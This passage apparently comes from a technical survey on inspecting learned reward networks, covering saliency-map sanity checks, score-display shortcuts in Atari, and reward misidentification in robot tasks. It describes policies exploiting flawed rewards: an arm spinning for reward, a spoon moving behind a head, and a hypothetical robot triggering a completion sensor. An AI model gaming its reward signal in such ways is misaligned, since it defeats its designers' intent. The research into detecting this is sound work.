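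In both environments, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Saliency maps and altered inputs show changes in the network's output, but the size of a change doesn't show how much it affects the best policy. A large change, such as rescaling every reward, can leave the best policy the same, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can matter a lot. Michaud and colleagues therefore call these methods conservative, meaning that they pick up major differences but also many irrelevant ones.

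The same network could still fail badly in a different environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. The learned reward would encourage the agent to go to this object, and the agent would earn a true return of 0. They didn't run this experiment, but the first hand-made test supports the prediction, since the network output about 1 when there was no goal. The agent can't remove the goal from the board in CoinFlipGoal, but it could in the new environment by reaching the added object.

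Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps and altered inputs to study reward networks for Atari games, and found that one relied on the score display.

### Altered inputs for robot rewards

When a robot's state is a list of numbers, the simplest altered input changes one of them. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, do this for a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers, and the user's instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop, determines which ones should matter. If $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise added to number $j$, the network's sensitivity to it is

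$$\left| R(s^{(j)}) - R(s) \right|$$

Hwang and colleagues build this test into training. A language model reads the instruction and lists the relevant inputs, and the training loss penalises sensitivity to all the others. On a real robot, the resulting rewards varied less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant inputs, as expected, since training had penalised almost the same thing. Regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best trajectory available, is a more telling measure. It was 44.8 percent lower when trajectories were chosen with these rewards than with a reward that received the instruction but had no penalty.

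As a way to inspect a reward network, the test has the same weakness as changing only Reacher's offset. Nine of the 19 numbers form a rotation matrix that describes the gripper's orientation, and changing only one of them generally gives an orientation that can't exist.

Moving real objects avoids this problem. In one experiment in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the robot had to learn a feature (a quantity from which a reward can be built) that depended on how close it was to a laptop. With only corrections to the robot's movements, every model learned high values near the initial position of the laptop and a cup, so none had identified the laptop as the cause. When the training data included examples in which the laptop moved away, one of the models learned a feature close to the correct one.

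Other alterations should leave the reward unchanged. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes editing robot images to partly hide the scene behind a hand or a box, change the background, or add and remove irrelevant objects. Each edited image keeps the original's progress value, which measures how much of the task is done. If a network gives an edited image a different value, it is responding to something irrelevant.

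Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's performance from eight video frames and a written instruction, with altered inputs. The robot had to open the middle drawer, but it sometimes opened the upper one. Robometer gave these failures an average score of 0.61, almost as high as the 0.64 it gave successes, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to recordings in which the middle drawer opened. It apparently responded to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction named.

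They then put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position after each simulated attempt, rendered the frames again and had the same model score them. The average for wrong-object failures fell to 0.19, while successes still averaged 0.61. Most of the score for a wrong-object failure had therefore come from moving the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues also address the problem TwoGoals raised of how to tell which differences in reward will affect a policy. They argue that training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it could replace. In the drawer task, an outcome could replace any other attempt, so the relevant comparison is with the overall average. Wrong-object failures originally scored well above that average, so training should make them more common. With the altered frames, they scored 0.19, below the new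 overall average of 0.27, so training shouldn't make them more common.

Both predictions held in training. With the original reward, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 25 percent of attempts, but with the altered frames they rose only to 16 percent, about the same as with the simulator's measure of success. On a real robot, policies trained in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of 120 trials with the original reward and 10.8 percent of 120 trials with the altered frames. The 95 percent interval for the difference is about 3 to 23 percentage points.

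The argument is exact only when training changes the policy slightly and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Its predictions still held in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy. The check also requires someone to label the initial policy's attempts by outcome, so it can find problems only with the kinds of failure that people have thought to label.

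## How far can a saliency map of a reward network be trusted?

Suppose an occlusion map of a Breakout reward network is brightest around the ball. A researcher might conclude that the network's output depends on the ball, that the network has learned to detect a ball about to hit a brick, or that a policy trained on this reward will break bricks. These claims concern the network's computation, what it has learned, and the behaviour it will produce, and each needs separate evidence.

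Most of the available tests of saliency maps use image classifiers or the policy and value networks of game-playing agents. Reward networks have rarely been tested this way, so some of what follows about them is inference.

### Does the map depend on the network?

If a saliency map reflects a network's computation, it should change when the computation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test maps of image classifiers in two ways. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared each new map with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on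 the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same in the parameter test even when every layer was random, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it. These maps can't help anyone debug a network, since a network that has learned nothing produces nearly the same ones.

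With integrated gradients, the signs in the map became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several more blocks of layers were. The method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the input appears in the map whatever the gradient is. For instance, a black pixel with value 0 gets a saliency of 0 from any network if the reference image is also black.

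Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network, and its output looked very much like some of the saliency maps. A map that neatly outlines the ball and paddle may therefore show only that they are in the image.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed on custom tasks where each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. A map can also change with the weights and still rank the pixels in the wrong order.

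### The Atari benchmark

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applies the parameter test to five methods that alter the image and record the change in output. The agents played Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout using deep Q-networks, which estimate the future return of each action. The researchers made maps for 1,000 states of each game.

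Most of the methods passed, but the maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, which the previous section adapted to rewards, depended little on the output layer. Huber and colleagues tried two fixes. Covering regions with black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Measuring the change only in the chosen action's output, instead of summing the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the learned weights. This fault shouldn't affect a reward network, which has only one output, but the benchmark didn't test any reward networks.

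To check whether the maps also highlighted the right pixels, Huber and colleagues used an insertion test. It starts with a fully covered image and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the image, from most to least salient. If the map is right, the network's output recovers quickly, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered. They ran the test with images covered in black and with images covered in random pixel values.

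The table shows average areas for the agents' Q-values, used here to measure how good each agent estimates its situation to be. The Q-values are the part of the benchmark closest to a reward. RISE averages the effects of many random masks.

| Map | Pac-Man, black covering | Pac-Man, random covering | Frostbite, black covering | Frostbite, random covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
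| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Occlusion by black squares did far better than a random map when the covering was black, but worse when it was random. The pattern reversed when Huber and colleagues switched to grey squares. The areas with random covering rose to 2.98 in Pac-Man and 3.54 in Frostbite, while those with black covering fell to about the level of a random map. The areas also varied widely between states. The Pac-Man area of 3.08, for example, had a standard deviation of 3.2.

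Such a map therefore shows how sensitive the network is to one alteration. Blurring is supposed to avoid the arbitrary choice of a colour, but its results also depended on the covering. Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide which alterations are meaningful for their application, then choose a method to match.

The insertion test has a similar weakness, because it also feeds the network altered images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that such tests are sensitive to the size and content of the altered regions, and that replacing pixels with a fixed value can confound the results. It also describes a benchmark that removes the most salient features and retrains the network, on which several saliency methods did little better than random rankings.

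### Images that no game would display

A game draws each frame from its internal state, which includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and the bricks. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) points out that blurring or masking a region changes the frame without changing this state. The game could never have drawn the resulting image, and the network's output for it may not be well defined.

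Blurring part of an image can change a reward network's output for two reasons. If the reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when a researcher blurs the ball, the network may have lost information about where the ball is. The reward may also fall because the blur leaves a grey smudge unlike anything in the training data, where no label or comparison constrained the network's output. The saliency map looks the same in both cases. Reward networks trained on expert rollouts are especially prone to this problem because those rollouts cover a narrow range of images.

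One solution is to change the state and render the image again, as Luo and colleagues did after putting the wrongly moved objects back. Another is to fill the masked region with realistic content chosen using data from the environment, though this takes more work than blurring it.

Gradients avoid the smudge but can miss real causes. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console as differentiable software, so researchers can check an explanation against a mechanism they know completely. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon. But the console places the cannon using a whole-number position, which doesn't change when the joystick input changes by a tiny amount. The ordinary gradient is therefore zero everywhere, which would suggest the joystick has no effect on the screen. When Maier and colleagues computed the gradient through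 a smoothed version of the position, all of it fell on the cannon. They haven't yet compared saliency methods this way or tested a learned network, but a gradient map misses the 5-centimetre threshold from the previous section for much the same reason.

### Stories that people tell from maps

Even an accurate map needs interpreting. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour. All 46 of these claims assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also explained the behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

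Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it's unclear what observation could show that it hadn't made this mistake. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the objects and see whether the prediction holds.

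They tested three such stories using ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the internal state directly. The game itself therefore drew every altered frame. They made saliency maps by computing gradients, by blurring parts of the frame and by masking whole objects.

In the best-known example, from Breakout, a tunnel's saliency depended on where the tunnel was, and not only on its being a tunnel. Agents often break a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The tunnel is bright in saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, and that a tunnel somewhere else should be bright too. But the tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks to the left, and more salient when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

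The next hypothesis concerned Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent might be using the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the display to zero at intervals, showed random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, usually by causing an early death, but the score's saliency over time stayed almost the same.

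For maps that mask objects, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of them statistically insignificant, although their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

The researchers had also noticed that enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close to the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid nearby enemies. Measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support this. With object maps, the correlation between distance and saliency was at most about 0.3 in absolute value for any enemy and had no consistent sign. When the researchers moved the enemies, it was below 0.07 for all five.

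The tests supported none of the three stories, and Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Three stories about two games are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because the behaviour was popular or unusual. The Breakout test also measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball. It shows that the map isn't good evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but the agent may still do so. In the Amidar score experiment, the map correctly indicated that the score affected the agent's play, but it couldn't show how.

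*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that such simpler claims can hold up. The researchers added up the saliency of the pixels in each object and expressed it as a share of the total. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 percent of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20 percent in agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell almost to zero during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on agents trained with any of the four algorithms.

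They also built versions of Pong with a second ball. When agents could reach only one of the two balls, they usually went for the one with the higher saliency. Agents that earned nothing for the second ball still gave it some saliency and sometimes played it. The main findings held with three other saliency methods. The researchers tested claims that an agent relied on an object by changing the object and watching the agent play, so they didn't need to explain the agent's strategy.

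### Diverse training and readable features

Whether people can make sense of a map may also depend on the network's training data. According to the diversity hypothesis, proposed in 2020, a network tends to develop features that people can interpret if and only if its training examples are varied enough. The variety has to be of the right kind. Varying the layout of objects, for example, should make object detectors interpretable, but not necessarily colour or texture detectors.

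The evidence comes from CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels at random. The researchers trained one network to choose actions and estimate the future return. They worked out how much each feature in a hidden layer added to or subtracted from this estimate, and found features that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

The researchers checked the buzzsaw feature by editing the network's weights to remove the feature's effect. The agent then died on buzzsaws in 12.76 percent of levels, up from 0.37 percent, while its other failures hardly changed, so the network had clearly been using the feature. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, the agent died on them in 32.2 percent of levels. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that they hadn't found.

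To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of them judged how many of each network's main features they could interpret. On average, they could interpret about 20 percent with 100 levels and 84 percent with 100,000. The networks' success rate on new levels rose from about 63 to 99 percent. One network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level, and its features often picked out irrelevant background objects. However, the judgements were subjective, the judges could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The researchers regard the hypothesis as highly unproven.

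If narrow training data also makes the saliency maps of reward networks harder to read, inspecting them would be less useful, because reward networks often train on narrow data, such as T-REX's 12 demonstrations per game. The maps would be hardest to read when the data does least to rule out a spurious cue.

### From policies to rewards

The randomisation tests apply to reward networks with little change. A researcher can randomise the layers of a reward network one by one, or train a second network on shuffled rewards, and compare the resulting maps with those of the original network. For a network trained on preferences, shuffling means assigning the winner of each comparison at random. Michaud and colleagues chose the raw gradient partly because it passes basic checks of this kind, but the checks they cite were run on image classifiers.

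The insertion test could also work on a reward network, since it needs only an image and a number. Its results would very likely still depend on the type of covering, because that dependence comes from the altered images rather than from anything specific to policies.

Explanations of a reward network should be easier to test than explanations of a policy. A policy acts over many steps, so it is hard to tell whether the agent is aiming at something. A reward network assigns one number to each transition, so there is no plan to infer. To test the guess that it penalises visible goals, a researcher only has to run it on a few altered transitions, without playing the game. But people are just as likely to see patterns that aren't there in a saliency map of a reward network as in one of a policy.

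A surprising bright spot is also more suspicious in a reward network than in a value network. An enemy at the far side of the screen may well affect future return, so a value network's output should depend on it. But if the designer wants to reward only the shot that destroys an enemy, most of the screen should be irrelevant to the reward. A bright spot in an irrelevant area needs an explanation, though it might be harmless.

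### When a change in output changes the policy

A policy depends on how the rewards of different states compare, which a saliency map doesn't show. Suppose an agent chooses once among three end states, and two networks have learned the following rewards.

| End state | True reward | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.98 | 9.8 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's choice | A | A | B |

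Network 1 multiplies the true reward by 10. Its outputs are off by as much as 9, but the agent still chooses A. Scaling is also harmless in longer tasks, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's expected return by the same constant, which leaves the policies in the same order. Network 2 is never off by more than 0.02, but it reverses the ranking of the best two states, so the agent chooses B. Michaud and colleagues describe saliency maps and altered inputs as conservative because of these two kinds of change.

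In this example, choosing B costs the agent only 0.02. A small error can do much more damage when the agent can collect it repeatedly. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. A learned reward is correct except that it also gives 0.02 for each step spent in one corner. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, staying in the corner forever is worth

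$$0.02 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99} = 2$$

Reaching the goal is worth at most 1. On a small board, the best policy for the learned reward is therefore to go to the corner and stay there, which earns a true return of 0.

A researcher could easily overlook this error on an occlusion map. Suppose masking the agent lowers the reward to 0 both at the goal and in the corner. The formula from the previous section, half the squared change in reward, gives a saliency of 0.5 at the goal and 0.0002 in the corner. If both maps used the same brightness scale, the corner would look black.

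The opposite mistake is also possible. The CoinFlipGoal network's outputs shifted in TwoGoals, but the policy trained on them did about as well as before. Michaud and colleagues suggest that better methods might start from measures such as EPIC, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences in scale and potential shaping. But EPIC needs a ground-truth reward, so it is of little use outside experiments.

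Saliency maps can still be useful for screening despite false alarms, because each false alarm adds only a little work. If a map highlights ten features and nine turn out to be harmless, the researcher has still cut thousands of pixels down to ten candidates, and can test each one with altered inputs.

Screening also has to catch most real faults, and the case that saliency maps can do this is weaker. The corner reward is too faint to notice, a gradient can be zero for an input that does affect the reward, and a map made from expert rollouts may never show the agent in the corner. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security, because the methods are not guaranteed to reveal a problem. A suspicious map is a good reason to run more tests, but they are still worth running when the map looks unremarkable.

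## When do learned rewards in video games read the score display?

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward network for this game and made occlusion maps of it. To their surprise, the score display was the most consistently important part of the image. They had trained a network for Breakout in the same way. Breakout also displays a score, but that network's maps were usually brightest around the ball.

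### Why the two networks differ

Each network receives the four most recent frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale, for a total of 28,224 numbers. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, turns them into one predicted reward. The training labels were 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. Four frames let the network detect movement, but also changes in the displayed score.

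Seaquest updates the score display in the same step as the reward. If the player destroys an enemy at step 10 and the score rises from 120 to 140, the network receives three frames that show 120 and one that shows 140. It can predict the reward by checking whether the score's pixels differ between the last two frames, without recognising the digits or the submarine.

Breakout updates the display one step after the reward. If the player breaks a brick at step 10, all four frames still show the old score. The new score first appears at step 11, when the correct reward is usually 0. A network that rewarded changes in the display would be wrong at both steps, so the learned network has to use something else. Michaud and colleagues suggest that it outputs 1 when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by moving the ball.

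### Removing the score

To check the maps, Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the frames and ran the networks without retraining them. The Breakout network still output 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest network's output became far noisier. This supports the claim that the Seaquest network depends on the display. They also believe that the network responds to any change in the display's pixels, but this result doesn't show that. One could test it by editing the digits in the newest frame when nothing else has happened and seeing whether the output rises to 1, but they don't report such a test.

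They then trained policies with and without the score on the screen, using either the true reward or a learned one. The learned rewards all came from networks trained with the score visible. The table gives each policy's return on the true reward, and its last column divides the learned-reward result by the true-reward result.

| Game | Score on screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
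|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Yes | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 0.41 |
| Seaquest | No | 934.0 | 540.0 | 0.58 |
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 0.39 |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 0.35 |

Removing the score narrowed the gap between the two Seaquest policies, raising the ratio from 0.41 to 0.58. The gap should have widened if relying on the score had harmed the policy. In Breakout, where the network's output hardly depended on the score, the ratio fell slightly.

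Removing the score display can't affect the true reward, yet the Seaquest policy trained on that reward lost 47 percent of its return, compared with 24 percent for the policy trained on the learned reward. Perhaps the policy itself had been using the display, as Atrey and colleagues found in Amidar, or perhaps returns vary a lot between runs. Michaud and colleagues give no error bars, so it's hard to tell.

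The table therefore doesn't show that reading the score does harm, but it's too weak to rule harm out. It covers only two games, with exact labels from the game instead of human judgements, and 10 million steps of training, whereas Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. trained their Atari agents for 50 million. Something else also held back the Seaquest policy. A network that detected every change in the display would have reproduced the true reward almost perfectly while the score was visible, but the policy earned only 41 percent as much.

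The weak signal in such a noisy reward can still guide training, because noise unrelated to the agent's behaviour tends to average out over many steps. The policy did better than random play, which suggests that the network had also learned something about the game itself.

A more direct experiment would be to train a second Seaquest reward network with the score hidden from the start. Researchers could then train policies on both networks' rewards, without the score on screen, and compare the policies over several runs. Michaud and colleagues report no such comparison.

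### Learning from comparisons

A network that learned from comparisons of clips could probably still use the score in Breakout, despite the delay before a new score appears. Christiano and colleagues used clips of 25 steps. If the player breaks a brick during any of the first 24 steps, the new score appears before the clip ends, so a network could often pick the better clip based on which score rose more.

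The size of the score can also reveal which clip comes from the better demonstration. In most games, Brown and colleagues started that clip at the same point in play as the other clip or later, so its score would usually be higher from the first frame. They hid the score because a network might otherwise just learn to recognise, for example, how many digits the score had.

Human labels might make the score display a less reliable shortcut. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, and to ignore whether one agent had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. A high score at the start of a clip would then be a poor predictor of which clip they chose. A rising score would still be a good predictor, because they were looking for many of the same events that earn points.

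### What researchers hid from the network

Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari games. This was already common but not universal. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) does not mention masking the score in its experiments on Enduro and on Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks.

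| Work | Hidden in every Atari game | Also hidden in particular games | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Score | Beam Rider: enemy ship count. Enduro: speedometer | The score could make the reward trivial to infer |
| Tucker and colleagues | No masking mentioned | None mentioned | None |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Score | None mentioned | To prevent the network from inferring the reward from the score |
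| Brown and colleagues | Score and lives left | Beam Rider: sector number and enemy ships left. Enduro: lower half of the dashboard. Seaquest: divers found and oxygen meter. Hero: power level and inventory | To stop the network from learning only to look at the score |

The way a game awards points explains some of the less obvious entries. Ibarz and colleagues explain that Enduro awards points continuously, in proportion to the car's speed, so the speedometer that Christiano and colleagues covered was almost a display of the current reward.

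Tucker and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which the reward network helps to distinguish the expert's play from the agent's. Their Enduro expert scored over 400 points and a random policy scored none, so here too the network could identify the expert from the display, using the car's race position on the dashboard alone. Their best policies learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. Tucker and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, and their results don't show whether the dashboard contributed.

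Christiano and colleagues also removed a source of information outside the image: the timing of episode endings. A simulated robot's episode often ends when it falls over, and an Atari episode ends when the player runs out of lives, so the agent can learn something about the task from the timing even if it never observes the reward. They hid the endings of Atari games from the agent, so that play appeared to be one continuous episode. For the robots, they replaced the early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

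Ibarz and colleagues hid the endings too, and as a result the agent in Seaquest never learned to surface the submarine before its air ran out. The penalty for a game ending was small, and the agent could make up for it by shooting more enemies in the time it saved. It scored about 500 points, while the same algorithm trained on the true reward scored 12,400. The second agent received far more feedback, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Ibarz and colleagues also attribute the low score to the preferences, which didn't convey how much more the divers were worth than the enemies.

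### Does masking solve the problem?

Brown and colleagues' occlusion maps, made after masking, show that their Seaquest network responded mainly to nearby enemies and the player's submarine, which is closer to what a designer would want. Masking may not be the only reason their network differs from the one Michaud and colleagues studied, because Brown and colleagues trained theirs on rankings of poor demonstrations instead of exact labels for expert play.

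The researchers' Enduro network still responded to the odometer, even though they had covered half the dashboard. If points accumulate in proportion to speed, the odometer is nearly a second score display. This didn't obviously hurt the policy, which scored 586.8, compared with 84 for the best demonstration. But it shows that researchers can easily miss a cue, even after studying a game's screen in order to mask it.

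Masking the score also can't fix faults unrelated to the display. Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score in all the games, but in some of them new policies still exploited frozen reward networks and lost points. The score was also hidden from the reward network in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

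Masking can also hide information the network needs. According to Farama, Seaquest awards points for each rescued diver and a bonus for the oxygen left when the submarine surfaces. Brown and colleagues covered both the diver count and the oxygen meter, so the four frames their network received did not always contain enough information to determine the correct reward. Two moments that look identical after masking may earn very different rewards. A researcher has to decide whether a display only reports the reward or contains information needed to calculate it, as the oxygen meter does.

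Masking the score inconsistently can cause problems. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally covered the score in slightly different places in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames. In the games that depended most on demonstrations, the agent's score fell to zero. They attribute this to the policy's learning algorithm, which was extremely sensitive to small differences between the two sets of frames. A reward network trained to score demonstrations above the agent's play could have a similar problem, because the position of the black rectangle would distinguish the two.

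Researchers could also replace the numbers in the display with random ones during training. The numbers would then give the network no useful information, and the frames would still look like the game. As with a black rectangle, this helps only with displays that researchers have already identified as a problem.

### Score displays outside games

Recordings of real tasks can also contain something that works like a score display, such as the brake light in the driving example from de Haan and colleagues. Covering the dashboard in that example has the same effect as covering the score in Atari.

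Suppose a factory robot learns to fit parts together from videos labelled as successes or failures, and a green lamp lights up whenever a sensor detects a finished part. The lamp would predict the labels very well, so a reward network might learn to detect the green light and ignore the part. Held-out videos that also showed the lamp wouldn't expose the problem, but an occlusion map could. Researchers could then cover the lamp, retrain the network and make a new map to see what the network used instead.

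A learned reward that reads the score display in Seaquest still encourages the agent to play well, because the agent can change the score only by earning points. Relying on a sensor to detect when a robot has finished a part could do more damage. The robot might find a way to trigger the sensor without finishing the part, and the reward network would reward it for doing so.

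## What other spurious cues do learned rewards pick up in control tasks?

A simulated robot's state contains many numbers, and any of them may correlate with reward in the training data, even without a score display. Tien and colleagues made the most detailed study of such cues. They used Reacher and two tasks in which a robot arm assists a person. In Feeding, the arm must bring a spoonful of food to the person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it must scratch a spot on the person's arm.

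They began with conditions that ought to favour reward learning. The network received every variable it needed to compute the ground-truth reward, and they used that reward to decide every comparison. To get trajectories of varying quality, they took a policy trained on the ground-truth reward and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories per task, which form 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs. Another 60 trajectories supplied 1,770 test pairs.

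They then trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the ground-truth reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three runs.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, policy trained on ground-truth reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
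| Learned return, policy trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, policy trained on ground-truth reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*: the learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well, but a policy optimised for it behaves badly.

### Is the reward at fault, or the optimiser?

A bad policy doesn't prove that the reward is bad, because reinforcement learning sometimes fails to find a good policy even with a perfect reward. To find out whether the reward or the optimiser was at fault, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score the good policy and the bad one. If it was the optimiser, the good policy would score higher.

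The last two rows of the table show the opposite. In Reacher, the bad policy had a learned return of 45.0 and the good one 3.4, although their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6. Optimising the learned reward further wouldn't lead to the good policy, since switching to it would lower the learned return.

The test can also show that the learned reward is not at fault. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 33 percent of the time, against 86 percent for the policy trained on the ground-truth reward. But the learned reward gave the good policy a score of 816 and the bad one 191, so the optimiser had failed. When the reward was learned from only 780 comparisons instead of 52,326, it did give a higher score to the bad policy trained on it. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah's reward is easier to learn because it depends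 almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs.

Outside experiments, a designer has no policy trained on the ground-truth reward. A good demonstration could take its place, as long as it starts from the same state as the rollout it is compared with.

### Why the arm spins

The Reacher policy folds the arm and spins it very fast. The test accuracy gave no sign of this. The test data included trajectories in which the arm folded up without reaching the target, and the network correctly scored them below successful ones, but the training data didn't include the fast spinning.

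Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the learned reward with respect to every input at each step of a rollout of the spinning policy. Some gradients had the wrong sign. The reward rose as the fingertip moved away from the target along one axis, and also with the torque on the second joint, which it should have penalised. The gradients for the two joint speeds were positive but small, reflecting a slight tendency in the training data for fast states to have high reward.

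The joint speeds look unimportant on the gradient map alone, so Tien and colleagues also plotted how widely each input varied over the rollout. The joint speeds varied enormously. To see why this matters, suppose, as an invented example, that a learned reward falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the target and rises by 0.01 for each unit of joint speed.

| Input | Gradient | Range in training data | Effect on reward | Range for the optimised policy | Effect on reward |
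|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Joint speed | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 200 | 2 |

The reward's gradient for distance is 100 times as large as its gradient for joint speed. In the training data, joint speed changes the reward by at most 0.1 per step, so it seldom affects which of two trajectories scores higher, and test accuracy stays high. But a policy that spins the arm at a speed of 200 gains 2 in reward per step, five times the most it could lose by ignoring the target.

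The relevant range is therefore the one a policy can reach. Tien and colleagues measured it after training the policy, when the damage was already visible. To find the fault earlier, an inspector could use the joints' physical speed limits. Multiplying the gradient by the range gives the exact change in the network's output only if the gradient is constant, which it rarely is in a neural network. Running the network at both ends of the range and comparing the outputs is safer.

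### Why the spoon goes behind the head

In the feeding task, the problem came from an input that the reward is supposed to use. The network receives the difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's along each axis. Let $d$ be the difference along the head's front-to-back axis, so $d$ is negative in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and positive behind it. The ground-truth reward penalises distance, so along this axis it behaves like $-|d|$.

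Nearly all the training trajectories approach the mouth from the front, where $d$ is negative and $-|d|$ equals $d$. Moving the spoon from −0.3 to −0.1 raises both by 0.2, so comparing such movements can't show which term is correct. Past the mouth, at $d = 0.2$, the correct term is −0.2 but the signed one is +0.2, which is higher than the 0 it gives at the mouth. The network had learned something close to the signed version, and the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the head and sometimes behind it.

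Tien and colleagues saw the fault when they followed the gradient through a whole rollout. With a correct reward, the gradient would turn negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth, but it stayed positive and almost constant. A gradient map of one state in front of the face would have looked right, because the reward should increase with $d$ there.

The Itch Scratching reward had the same fault along one axis. It also gave too much weight to the commands for the last two of the arm's seven joints, and the policy turned the end of the arm in circles while staying near the itch.

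### What made the rewards worse

Eight of Reacher's thirteen inputs, including the joint speeds, have no effect on the ground-truth reward. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features, the policy improved drastically, almost in proportion to the number removed. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the main fault was the sign of $d$, which isn't a distractor.

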